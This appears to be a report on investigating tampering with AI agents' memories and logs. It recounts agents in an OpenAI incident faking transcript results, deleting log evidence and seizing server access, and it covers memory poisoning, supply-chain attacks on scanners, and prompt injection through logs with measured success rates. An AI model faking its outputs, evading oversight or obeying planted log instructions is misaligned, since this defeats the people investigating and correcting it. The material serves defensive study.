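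METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The model had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The model behind the other 95% was unavailable because OpenAI had shut it down. A reviewer model from a different developer would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, although any model can be misled by what it reads.

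### False results in the transcripts

In one transcript, an agent runs a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had found a way to make the transcript show a false result. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

OpenAI had not set up an automated grader to check whether the agents had solved their tasks honestly, but the agents believed that one would read their transcripts. All the false results that METR found were small, obvious tests, and METR saw no sign that agents had used them to hide the attack from people.

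The simulated intruders in Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests changed log entries after the software had written them. These agents, by contrast, supplied false information while the software was writing the entry, so a hash chain would only have protected the false result from later changes. The false results were detectable because they did not fit the commands and because the agents' preparations appeared earlier in the same transcripts. A believable false result would have been much harder to notice.

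The true number is probably higher than 96, because METR's search missed a false result by the agent that had started the message board. An earlier, broader search for deception had found none of the false results, and METR learned of them only during its third visit. If OpenAI had not invited METR back with more data, METR's report would probably not have mentioned the false results.

Agents also tried to delete evidence. Some edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, which a separate mechanism had recorded. METR saw no case of an agent successfully changing an earlier part of its real transcript. This supports keeping an agent's log where the agent cannot write to it, although the false results show that this is not enough.

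OpenAI's report seems to contradict METR on this point. It says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, yet the transcripts OpenAI gave METR contained false results. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI had not observed these cases. Neither report explains the difference. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope. The reports also disagree on smaller matters. For the same discovery on 10 July, METR mentions two working Hugging Face credentials and OpenAI lists 14.

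### What METR could not check

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it. METR found agents trying to edit or delete messages but no successful attempt. It considers serious alteration unlikely but cannot rule it out, partly because it had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents had especially extensive access. If OpenAI had anchored the board's hash every hour, investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed the older messages.

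Authorship was uncertain too, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. To identify who wrote the rest, METR had to match messages to transcripts.

METR relied on OpenAI's statements for some points. OpenAI stated that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI also stated that it had erased an older message board when it replaced the server on 6 July, and that nothing critical to the incident had happened between 26 June and that date. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement. OpenAI reported that it had preserved the old server's storage on 5 July, so an investigator with access to that copy might be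 able to check OpenAI's account of the earlier period.

OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike. According to OpenAI (2026), CrowdStrike helped to validate its understanding of what the models had done on OpenAI's network and on Hugging Face's. However, CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so it was not an investigator answerable to the public.

### File accesses that Copilot did not log

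The Hugging Face investigators had to look for false entries, but in another case entries were missing. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. When Copilot opened a file to answer a question, it normally recorded this in the customer's audit log. But when Korman asked it to summarise a file but not include a link to it, Copilot produced the summary and the log did not show that it had used the file.

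The customer's log could be incomplete even though no intruder had altered anything. An employee about to leave a company could have used Copilot to read confidential files without leaving the usual evidence, perhaps without even intending to avoid the log. Hashing the entries would not have revealed the missing evidence.

Korman found the gap by doing something he knew should produce an entry and checking whether it did. The hospital could test its own agent the same way, by having it post a harmless letter and looking for the entry. But one successful test would cover only one way of making the request, and Korman's discovery depended on a small change of wording.

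Customers depended on Microsoft, which ran the logging service, to fix the problem, and it did so that August. Korman said Microsoft told him it did not plan to notify customers. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had publicly described the same problem a year earlier, so the gap may have affected many months of logs. Korman's test could not show how many file accesses had gone unrecorded. A customer investigating an old leak might find some of them in saved Copilot conversations, but could not use the audit log to work out where to look.

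### Recommendations planted in assistants' memories

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that ordinary companies were trying to plant advertising in AI assistants' memories, a form of memory poisoning. The companies' websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened an assistant with a request already filled in. The request was for a summary, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

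Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants that had appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. They could count the links because the instructions were in the web addresses. The count shows that companies were attempting this, but not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. Answering those questions would require the assistants' memories and a record of how they got there.

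Microsoft says in a June 2026 post that Copilot now records changes to its memory in the customer's audit log. Security staff can search for these entries through a field called MemoryUpdated, and combine that field with their other data to investigate an incident or set up an alert. For instance, they could look for a memory change soon after someone opened a document from outside the organisation.

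Microsoft says it wants investigators to be able to trace a memory from the content Copilot read, to what it saved, to the effect on later conversations. The feature it describes as available mainly shows when memory changed. If the hospital's agent had such a log, the contractor could learn that something in memory had changed at 09:03 on Friday. The contractor would need other records to connect the change to the stranger's email, and a record of what the agent retrieved to connect it to Monday's letter.

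Whether a customer gets these entries also depends on its licence and settings. A hospital would need to check before an incident that its account produces them, and the Copilot flaw is a good reason to test this by deliberately changing a memory. The post does not report any investigation in which the new entries identified an attacker.

### Hidden entries in Windows logs

The Windows event log, a much older kind of record that lists events such as logins, provides a more encouraging precedent. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, including one that could remove chosen entries from the log. In December 2017, the Dutch security company Fox-IT showed that the removed entries could be recovered.

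Each entry in a Windows log begins with its own length, which software uses to find the next entry. To hide an entry, the tool increased the stated length of the one before it to cover both. Windows then skipped the hidden entry, so ordinary software no longer displayed it, although it was still in the file.

Fox-IT wrote a program that searches for entries hidden inside other entries and restores them. An investigator who finds a hidden entry learns what the intruder wanted to conceal and has good evidence that someone used the tool that hid it. The program works only on a copy of the original log file. If the contractor only exported the entries that Windows displays, the export would probably leave out the hidden ones.

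Fox-IT could work out the method because the tool had leaked. The recovery also relied on the tool leaving the old data in place, so it would have failed if an intruder had overwritten the entry. Recovery from agent memory is similarly unreliable, because deleted text only sometimes survives in a database file.

### Tampering that never becomes a case

Investigators can only describe tampering that somebody noticed. The false results that METR found were clumsy tests, Fox-IT knew what to look for because it had the tool, and the companies in Microsoft's study had put their instructions in plain view. More careful tampering may leave no case to study. Ten known incidents could be all that took place, or 1% of a thousand. Collecting more cases would not show which, because the number of unnoticed incidents would still be unknown. Experiments with planted alterations can measure a detection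 rate, but only for the alterations that researchers thought to plant.

Published cases also depend on what the operator chooses to share. The agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, outside the period OpenAI had set for METR. After the first visit, METR proposed that OpenAI share broader data, but OpenAI chose to go ahead with what it had already provided. It agreed to supply most of what METR wanted only after the second visit. METR stands by its conclusions, but says that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

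Shortly before METR agreed the terms of this investigation with OpenAI, it called for investigations that also trace such behaviour back to a model's training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The hospital may have even less influence than METR had. If an outside company hosts the hospital's scheduling agent, that company will decide which logs the contractor sees, unless the contract already entitles the hospital to them.

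## Recorded cases of maintenance and inspection tools spreading malicious code

Technicians have carried viruses into the systems they came to service. In 2026, thieves took over a security scanner and used it to collect passwords and keys from the systems it was checking. A hospital that hires a contractor to read its logs therefore has to decide first whether to let the contractor's diagnostic laptop onto its network.

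### Infected equipment on site

In early October 2012, a power company reported a virus in the computers that controlled a turbine. ICS-CERT (2012), the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, traced it to an outside technician's USB drive. The technician had used the drive to install software updates while the plant was shut for equipment upgrades, without knowing it was infected. The virus infected about ten computers and delayed the plant's restart by about three weeks. ICS-CERT called it "crimeware" in one published version of its report and a variant of the Mariposa virus in another, so it was probably ordinary criminal software and not an attack aimed at the plant.

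The hospital faces much the same risk from an honest contractor. The main difference is that the technician came to make changes to computers, while the hospital's contractor mostly needs to read from them.

ICS-CERT described another infected drive in the same report. An employee at a power station used it to back up the settings of control computers. When the drive became unreliable, he asked the company's IT staff to inspect it, and their antivirus software found three pieces of malicious code, one of them sophisticated. ICS-CERT then found signs of the sophisticated code on two engineering workstations that the plant depended on and had never backed up. The report does not establish whether the drive infected the workstations or the workstations infected the drive. ICS-CERT recommended cleaning such a drive before each use, or using write-once discs. The same advice would suit a contractor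 who copies an agent's memory files onto a portable drive.

TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had a much more expensive outbreak in August 2018, but it came from installing a new machine rather than inspecting an old one. TSMC (2018) blamed "misoperation" during the installation of the machine's software. According to TSMC's annual report, the machine already contained malicious code, and staff connected it to the network without first confirming that it was clean. The virus, a variant of WannaCry according to SecurityWeek, spread despite the firewalls and halted production for two days. TSMC put the loss at US$85 million. WannaCry had spread worldwide a year earlier, so an ordinary virus scan would probably have found it. TSMC later introduced an automated system to prevent staff from installing unprotected equipment.

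### How intruders took over the Trivy scanner

Trivy is a free program, maintained by the company Aqua Security, that searches software for known security flaws. Developers often use GitHub, a service that stores code and runs automated jobs on it, to run Trivy whenever they change their code.

The attack on Trivy began in late February 2026, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Intruders exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's automated jobs to steal a privileged access token, which works like a password for software. The maintainers disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. The replacement took a few days, according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), and the intruders could have used a still-valid token during that time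 to steal the new credentials. The hospital could make the same mistake if it changed its agent's passwords one by one while an intruder was still connected.

On the evening of 19 March, the intruders published a malicious release of Trivy, version 0.69.4. They also altered trivy-action and setup-trivy, two companion programs that install and run Trivy inside GitHub's automated jobs. Users usually request a version of these programs by its tag, a label that someone with enough access can move to different code. The intruders moved 76 of the 77 tags on trivy-action and all seven on setup-trivy. An organisation that had kept to an old version by using one of these tags would therefore have run the malicious code without choosing to update.

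To hide the change, the intruders copied the author, date and description of each original version of trivy-action. But Aqua Security found that a forged version dated 2021 followed one from March 2026, and that the forged versions lacked the originals' digital signatures. GitHub's website still showed an "Immutable" badge beside every altered tag, possibly because the intruders had locked the tags after moving them.

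GitHub also identifies each saved version by a hash, which nobody can move to different code. Organisations that requested trivy-action by the hash of a safe version generally avoided the attack, unless that version was from before 9 April 2025. Those older versions fetched setup-trivy by its tag, so a user could have the correct copy of trivy-action and still receive the malicious setup-trivy. If the hospital fixes the version of a contractor's tool, it also has to check what the tool downloads when it runs.

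The intruders set up Trivy's release system to download malicious files while building the program and to skip a validation step. They did not change the main copy of the source code, so reading it would not have exposed the malicious release.

Aqua Security says its team had identified and contained the attack by 20:38 UTC, about three hours after it began. GitHub lists the malicious release as available for about three hours, but the altered setup-trivy for about four and the altered trivy-action for about twelve, until the next morning. On 22 March, the intruders used a separately stolen login to publish two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software. Those versions were available for about ten hours.

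### What the scanner stole

The altered trivy-action ran a 204-line file. Roughly the first half stole credentials and the rest was the genuine scanning code, so a user would have seen a normal scan with normal results.

On GitHub's own machines, the malicious half searched the memory of the program running the job, where GitHub keeps the customer's secrets. On machines run by customers, it searched more than 50 locations for cloud passwords, database passwords, encryption keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that misspelled Aqua Security's name. If sending failed and it had a suitable token, it created a public page on the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the encrypted bundle there. It then deleted its temporary files.

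On a developer's computer, Trivy release 0.69.4 stole credentials while the real scanner ran, and it also installed a small program that kept checking an outside address for further code to run. At first the address led to a joke music video, but by 22 March it was supplying malicious code. If the hospital's contractor had updated Trivy on the diagnostic laptop that evening, the laptop could have carried this program to every later customer, even after the contractor went back to a safe version.

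### The European Commission's data

On 19 March, the European Commission was using a compromised version of Trivy that it had received through normal software updates. That day, an intruder obtained a key to part of the Commission's Amazon cloud account, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. The intruder created an additional key under an existing user's name, so cancelling only the stolen key would not have shut the intruder out. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March and secured the account the next day.

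By then the intruder had copied about 91.7 GB of compressed data (340 GB uncompressed) from websites belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. The data included names, email addresses and at least 51,992 files related to outgoing email. These files were mostly automatic notices with little content, but some returned messages may contain what members of the public had written. A criminal group called ShinyHunters published the data on 28 March.

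CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the key was stolen through Trivy. It bases this on the date, the intruder's interest in Amazon credentials, and the Commission's use of a compromised version at the time. The compromised version is the strongest evidence, because many thieves look for Amazon credentials and the date could be a coincidence. CERT-EU does not mention any record of the key leaving the Commission's systems, but theft through Trivy is still much more likely than an unrelated theft on the same day.

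CERT-EU found no sign that the intruder altered a website or moved into the Commission's other Amazon accounts. It does not report malicious code spreading through the Commission's network. The damage it describes came from a stolen key, so scanning the Commission's computers for viruses afterwards would not have ended the intruder's access.

### From one scanner to another

Checkmarx sells software that, like Trivy, searches code for security flaws. Checkmarx (2026) believes that intruders used credentials stolen through Trivy to enter its GitHub repositories on 19 March. Four days later, the intruders published malicious versions of Checkmarx's own scanning tools. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, found that they had altered all 91 tags of one tool, whereas earlier reports had identified only one altered tag.

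Checkmarx also struggled to shut the intruders out. They copied data from its repositories on 30 March, published further malicious tools on 22 April and released a malicious plugin on 9 May. The security company Mandiant found no evidence of them inside Checkmarx's systems after 22 April. Checkmarx thinks they used access gained in March to publish the May plugin through an outside marketplace.

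One of the tools altered in April, the Checkmarx tool, spread the attack further. Developers at Bitwarden, which makes a password manager, used it to check their code. According to the blogger Robert, Bitwarden says this is why a malicious version of its command-line program was available for about an hour and a half that evening. Bitwarden says the intruders did not reach its users' stored passwords. The security company Sophos advises anyone affected by the April attacks to assume that thieves also took the configuration files of AI assistants, including any keys in them.

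### LiteLLM and the agents that use it

LiteLLM is a free component that lets a program send requests to AI models from different companies. Its developers ran Trivy automatically as a security check on their own code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain how that check let the intruders in. LiteLLM's system downloaded Trivy without specifying a version and ran it in the same environment as every other release step. The passwords for publishing LiteLLM were permanently stored there, so the compromised scanner could read them, even though a scan doesn't need them.

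On 24 March, the intruders uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public library where programmers get Python packages. These versions searched for passwords and keys, much as the altered Trivy had. LiteLLM's source code was unchanged, and its official packaged version was safe because it used a fixed list of components.

The published figures for the damage differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, and Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites another programmer's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI removed the files and has the most complete records, so its figure is probably the best of the three. The download counts don't measure the number of victims, because automated systems may download the same component many times a day.

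PyPI also used its figure to estimate how many users fetched the newest version automatically. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute. The malicious versions had about 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, so the share was roughly

$$\frac{119{,}000/152}{1{,}700}\approx 46\%$$

This agrees with PyPI's estimate of 40 to 50%.

Some of the people affected may never have heard of LiteLLM. Willison reports that 2,337 other packages depended on it and that 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM lists software for building AI agents among the ways it could have reached users. If the hospital's scheduling agent had been built on one of those packages that day, the thieves might have obtained the password to its memory database. They could then have changed the clinic's address directly, and the hospital might have hired a contractor to investigate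 tampering that began with another company's security scan.

### Clean tools in an intruder's hands

An intruder can also misuse an unaltered inspection tool. Velociraptor is a free forensic program that investigators use to monitor and search other people's computers. In August 2025 an intruder installed it on a victim's network and used it to download and run the code editor Visual Studio Code. The intruder probably wanted the editor's remote-access feature, according to Sophos' *Velociraptor incident response tool abused for remote access* (2025). Turning that feature on set off an alert.

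Cisco Talos, another group of security researchers, later found Velociraptor in a ransomware attack. These intruders had installed an outdated version with a flaw that could let someone take over the computer. Talos could not determine whether they had used the flaw. The security company Arete states that they did, but Talos's discussion of the flaw does not support that claim.

Comparing a program's hash with the maker's published value could have exposed an altered copy of Trivy. It would not have helped in the Sophos case, because the intruder had installed a legitimate copy of Velociraptor. To recognize that the installation was unauthorized, the hospital would need a record of which computers its contractor was allowed to run Velociraptor on, and when. Without one, staff who found it on a server might assume the contractor had put it there.

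In the European Commission case, a compromised scanner apparently supplied the intruder's first key. The intruder then ran TruffleHog, a legitimate program that searches for exposed passwords and keys, to look for more.

### What allows a tool to spread code

An infected tool can do only what its access allows. The technician's USB drive could infect the turbine computers because installing updates involves changing those computers. Trivy could take LiteLLM's publishing passwords because the developers had left them where the scanner ran. Access that is convenient but unnecessary for an examiner can therefore make an infection serious. Theft by a scanner may also be hard to notice, since scanners normally open large numbers of files.

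A device that moves between systems can spread malicious code, as when a contractor's laptop carries an infection from one customer to the next. A downloaded scanner can spread it without moving between customers, because its publisher can send the same malicious release to thousands of them in an afternoon.

People also tend to exempt these tools from the checks they apply to other things. TSMC's staff connected a new machine without confirming that it was clean. The Commission received a compromised scanner from its usual supplier through its usual updates, so its staff had little reason to suspect it. Even a valid digital signature may not show that a release is safe if an intruder controls the system that produces releases. GitHub's instructions for checking Trivy include checking when a release was signed, as well as whether the signature is valid, to confirm that it was signed before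 the attack.

Automatic updates can install malicious code before anyone else has had time to discover it. The first report of malicious code in LiteLLM reached PyPI 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI took another 1 hour 12 minutes to block it. PyPI suggests setting installation software to ignore anything published in the previous three days, which would have avoided both malicious versions. This delay can also hold back urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends exempting them. The delay might not have worked against the altered trivy-action if the software had relied on the stated dates, because the intruders had copied dates from years earlier.

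A tool can spread malicious code even when some of these conditions are absent. Automatic updates were not involved at the power plant or at TSMC, where someone connected the equipment by hand. High privilege and a missing or ineffective check seem to have mattered in every case of an infected tool described here, but the published accounts aren't detailed enough to show what would have happened without them.

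### How common such cases are

Technicians often connect equipment to other people's systems, and most of those visits presumably spread no malicious code. A handful of bad cases arguably doesn't justify delaying an urgent inspection. The hospital's agent may still be posting letters to Mill Lane while the contractor waits for permission to connect.

No one can answer this objection by calculating how often inspections spread malicious code, because the case reports don't count the inspections that went well. ICS-CERT responded to 198 reported incidents in the year to September 2012, but it gives no figure for maintenance visits. That total excludes the turbine infection, which the company reported in October. One of the year's reports, a suspected hack of a water utility in Illinois, was most likely caused by a worn pump.

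The installation figures for LiteLLM, which is not an inspection tool, come closer to a usable total. At 15 to 20 million installations a week, 119,000 malicious downloads would be between one in 6,500 and one in 8,700 of a year's installations. It would be a mistake to apply that rate to other software, since LiteLLM is in the calculation only because someone attacked it. Most packages would have a rate of zero for the same year.

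Counting cases is also difficult. The Trivy, Checkmarx, LiteLLM, Bitwarden and European Commission incidents all appear to stem from one theft in February, so they could be counted as five cases or one. Yet Hartman reports a Mandiant estimate that the wider campaign affected more than 1,000 business software environments. An organisation could use a scanner safely for ten years and then lose its credentials on the same evening as everyone else, a pattern that an average rate per scan would conceal.

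The missing rate could change whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose an infected tool would cause a loss as large as TSMC's US$85 million. The case reports are compatible with this happening on one visit in 10,000 or one in ten million. At the higher rate, the expected loss would be $8,500 per visit, and spending an hour checking the laptop would be well worth it. At the lower rate, the expected loss would be $8.50, and the hour might cost more than it saved.

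The hospital's risk is probably higher than the average for routine maintenance, because the contractor it is calling in specialises in suspected intrusions and so spends much of the year connecting to systems that may already be infected. But refusing the inspection would leave the suspected intrusion uninvestigated. When IT staff at the power station inspected the faulty USB drive, their findings led ICS-CERT to discover malicious code on two important workstations. CERT-EU still recommends regular vulnerability scans after the Trivy breach. LiteLLM's developers decided to keep scanning their code, but in a separate environment from the one that publishes their releases.

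## Tests of attacks on inspection tools

Intruders had altered the Trivy scanner so that it stole passwords. Even with a clean laptop and genuine programs, the hospital's contractor could be attacked when opening copies of the scheduling agent's memory and logs, because an intruder may have prepared some of those files for whoever examines them. A file can exploit a bug in the program that reads it, a saved object can run code as it loads, and a sentence can mislead an AI model summarising the evidence.

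### Files that exploit the program reading them

A forensic program has to interpret dozens of file formats, most of which contain numbers describing their own layout. A disk's index might list a file name as 20 characters long. If the program reserves space for 20 characters and then copies in 2,000 without checking, the surplus overwrites neighbouring data in the computer's working memory. The program often crashes, but if someone has chosen the surplus carefully, the computer may run part of it as instructions. This is called a parsing flaw because it occurs during parsing, when the program works out the structure of its input.

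The security company iSEC Partners looked for such flaws in 2007. It spent six months on two programs, the commercial EnCase and the free Sleuth Kit, according to Mah (2007) in *Security holes found in forensics software*. The researchers fed the programs deliberately damaged data and watched for failures. Palmer and Stamos (2007), in *Breaking Forensics Software*, say that important security flaws appeared within minutes. They criticise buyers for checking only that a program collects evidence correctly when no attacker is present.

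EnCase's maker, Guidance Software (2007), disagreed, saying that the tests used intentionally corrupted data and revealed only a few minor bugs unrelated to security. An intruder can also corrupt data intentionally, so the test conditions were realistic, although a crash doesn't prove that an attacker could run code. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* (Liston, 2007) lists nine entries from that August in the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, three for EnCase and six for The Sleuth Kit. Version 2.09 of The Sleuth Kit fixed its flaws, and EnCase 6.7 was due to fix most of the others, according to *Guidance Software response to iSEC report on EnCase* (Stamos, 2007).

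A later paper, *Gaslight Revisited* (Paruchuri, Case and Richard, 2020), presents a tool that alters data as a forensic program reads it, for instance by replacing a block with zeros or flipping the sign of a number. Their tests found eight errors in The Sleuth Kit, all failures to check a value before using it. The errors caused crashes and oversized memory requests, and the researchers think they could also let an attacker run code. Many commercial and free products include code from The Sleuth Kit, so the contractor might depend on it without knowing.

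A crash alone can help an intruder. Paruchuri and colleagues warn that a program may return only partial results and that busy investigators often don't notice. If a damaged record stopped the contractor's program halfway through the memory store, the contractor might report that the store contained nothing about Mill Lane.

### Signal's test of Cellebrite

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells two programs that police use to examine phones. UFED copies a phone's data to a Windows computer, and Physical Analyzer makes the copy searchable. Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app, tested both. Its creator, Moxie Marlinspike, reported in *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective* (moxie0, 2021) that a specially formatted file in any app on the phone could run code on the examiner's computer. The code could add or remove messages in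 the current report and in every past or future report on that computer, without changing timestamps or causing checksums to fail. Cellebrite's software included a video component from 2012 that lacked more than a hundred security updates.

Signal's video shows a harmless version of the attack, which displays a message on the examiner's screen. It doesn't show an altered report, but code that can display a message could probably also change any file that the forensic program can change. Signal was not a neutral tester, since Cellebrite had recently announced that it could extract Signal messages. Signal offered to share the details of the flaws only if Cellebrite disclosed the phone vulnerabilities it relied on.

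Within days, Cellebrite released an update that limited which of its products could extract data from iPhones. It said it had found no real-world case of anyone exploiting the flaw. Pfefferkorn (2021), who had done some consulting for Signal, points out in *I Have a Lot to Say About Signal's Cellebrite Hack* that Cellebrite did not explain how it reached that conclusion. She expected little effect on past convictions, because speculation that a report was altered is unlikely to persuade a judge.

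The hospital would be in a similar position if the contractor's laptop became infected. Malicious code on the laptop could alter both the contractor's report and the report's hash. If the hospital had kept its own hash of the original evidence elsewhere, a second examiner could check the evidence against that hash and read the evidence with different software.

### Saved objects that run code as they load

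Python, the language of much AI software, can save an object to a file in a format called pickle and restore it later. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and loading the file runs them. These instructions can call functions, including ones that start other programs. This is by design, so malicious code can run even if the loading program has no bugs. Python's documentation warns people to load only pickles they trust.

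An agent's files may include several pickles. Some software uses one to save the texts that belong to a vector index. Checkpoints (snapshots that let an agent resume a task) and files of model weights may also be pickles. If an intruder had replaced the hospital's index with a malicious one, the contractor could run the intruder's code just by opening the index to search for "Mill Lane". Copying or hashing the file would not run the code, because neither rebuilds the object.

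Avoiding pickle does not fully remove the problem. In 2025 the developers of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, fixed a flaw in its checkpoint loader (CVE-2025-64439). The loader could create Python objects from JSON, a plain-text format that people usually consider safe, so a crafted checkpoint could run code.

Some scanners examine a pickle for dangerous function calls without loading it. In 2025, the security company JFrog reported three ways to evade one of them, PickleScan. In one case, PickleScan stopped scanning a slightly damaged archive that the program loading the model could still open. PickleScan's developers fixed the flaws, but a scanner of this kind fails whenever it reads a file differently from the program that loads it. A format that cannot contain instructions is safer. Safetensors, for example, stores only a model's numbers and their labels. For the hospital's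 agent, the contractor could ask for the memories as plain text and leave the original index unopened.

### A debugging tool that accepted commands from web pages

MCP Inspector is a debugging tool from Anthropic that developers use to test the connections between agents and their tools. It has a page that runs in the developer's browser and a background program that can start other programs on the same computer. Before version 0.14.1, the background program did not check who was sending it requests. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) shows that a malicious website could therefore send it commands when a developer visited the site with the tool running.

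The contractor could lose control of the laptop by looking up an error message on a website that exploited this flaw, even if the files being examined were harmless. The attack involved neither a saved object nor the system under inspection. Limiting the tool to connections from the laptop itself would not have helped, because the request came from the laptop's own browser.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by requiring a secret token for each session and checking which website a request came from. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits the discovery to Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable. Lumelsky also found copies of the tool that anyone on the internet could reach but reported no attacks on them.

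### Log entries that mislead an AI reader

Even an accurate log often contains text that outsiders wrote, such as the names of files they uploaded. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore treats a log as untrusted input whenever a language model reads it. Older methods of obstructing investigators include destroying, hiding and counterfeiting evidence, but *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) finds none of these methods aimed at a reader that treats evidence as instructions.

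At the hospital, the log entry for the stranger's email might include the subject line, where the stranger could have claimed that the IT department had already investigated the message and found it harmless. A person would probably wonder why a stranger was reporting the IT department's findings, but an AI model might accept the claim and leave the email out of its summary.

Tenable demonstrated the problem on Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google assistant that summarises logs for customers who rent Google's computers. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, published in March 2025, describes instructions hidden in the part of a web request that normally identifies the visitor's browser. The attacker needed no account with the victim, because a public web service logs requests from anyone. When the researchers, acting as the victim, asked the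 assistant to explain the log entry, its summary included a link to a fake login page. The user could see the planted text only by expanding the details.

Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) later suggests a more serious attack. The assistant had permission to look up a customer's cloud resources, so planted text might get it to put confidential details into a link. Tenable said this "should be possible" but did not demonstrate it. Google's fix removed clickable links from log summaries. That makes it harder to lure a user to a fake page, but planted text could still change what a summary reports.

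### How often planted text misled a model

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often text planted in logs misleads a model that reads them. They had GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, read artificial security logs and do one of three jobs: classify an entry as harmful or harmless, summarise it, or recommend what to do about it. One kind of planted text ordered the model to ignore its instructions, another claimed to come from security staff, a third imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict, and a fourth imitated encoded data. The test of each combination of job, planted text and defence included 120 harmful entries.

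A summary counted as a success for the attacker if it left out the attack, played it down or called it harmless. For each job, the table compares the average success rate across all kinds of text with the rate for the most successful kind.

| Defence | Average, all jobs | Best attack on classification | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
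| Label log fields as untrusted | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Label fields and remove suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Label fields and restrict the wording of answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages make the defences look better than they are because they include kinds of text that almost never worked, and an attacker would presumably use one that did. Restricting the wording of answers gave the lowest average, but the best attacks on classification and summaries still succeeded about a third of the time. With 120 entries, each of the larger rates has a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points, so the 35% and 38% for summaries are not meaningfully different.

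Summaries were the easiest to manipulate, and a contractor with thousands of log entries would probably want them most. The imitation of a finished log succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries. None of those summaries explicitly labelled the attack harmless, but they mostly omitted it or described it mildly. Software that searched the summaries for false verdicts would have missed nearly all of these successes.

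Direct orders to ignore instructions never changed a classification, although Pandey and Bhujang's simulation, based on earlier research, had predicted a 92% success rate without defences. Results for one generation of models don't carry over reliably to the next, so the figures in the table could be too high or too low for a newer model.

### When the reader can also run commands

The model in those tests could only write an answer. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, gave eight models tools for running commands and asked them to investigate faults in cloud systems. Shah planted 32 harmful instructions in logs and other records, many of them written to look like official repair advice, and tested each one five times on each model. The test software intercepted the commands, so none of them took effect.

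The first two columns of figures below give the share of trials in which a model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one. In the first column, the model had permission to fix problems. In the second, Shah told it to report its findings and not to fix anything. The last column gives the share of trials in which a model with permission to fix problems ran a dangerous command after reading a log with nothing planted in it.

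| Model | Planted command, fixes allowed | Planted command, report only | Dangerous command, harmless log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

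Every model that had run planted commands did so much less often when instructed only to report its findings. A report is also what the hospital wants, since the contractor's job is to find out what happened. But Llama still ran planted commands in 30% of trials with this instruction, so an instruction is not a dependable safeguard. A model without a tool for running commands could not have run any of them.

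Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score is less certain than it looks. Shah calculates that its true rate could be up to 2.3%, treating all 160 trials as independent. But they consist of 32 instructions repeated five times. Counting only the 32 instructions, the formula used earlier for the email experiments gives an upper limit of

$$\frac{3.84}{32+3.84}\approx 10.7\%$$

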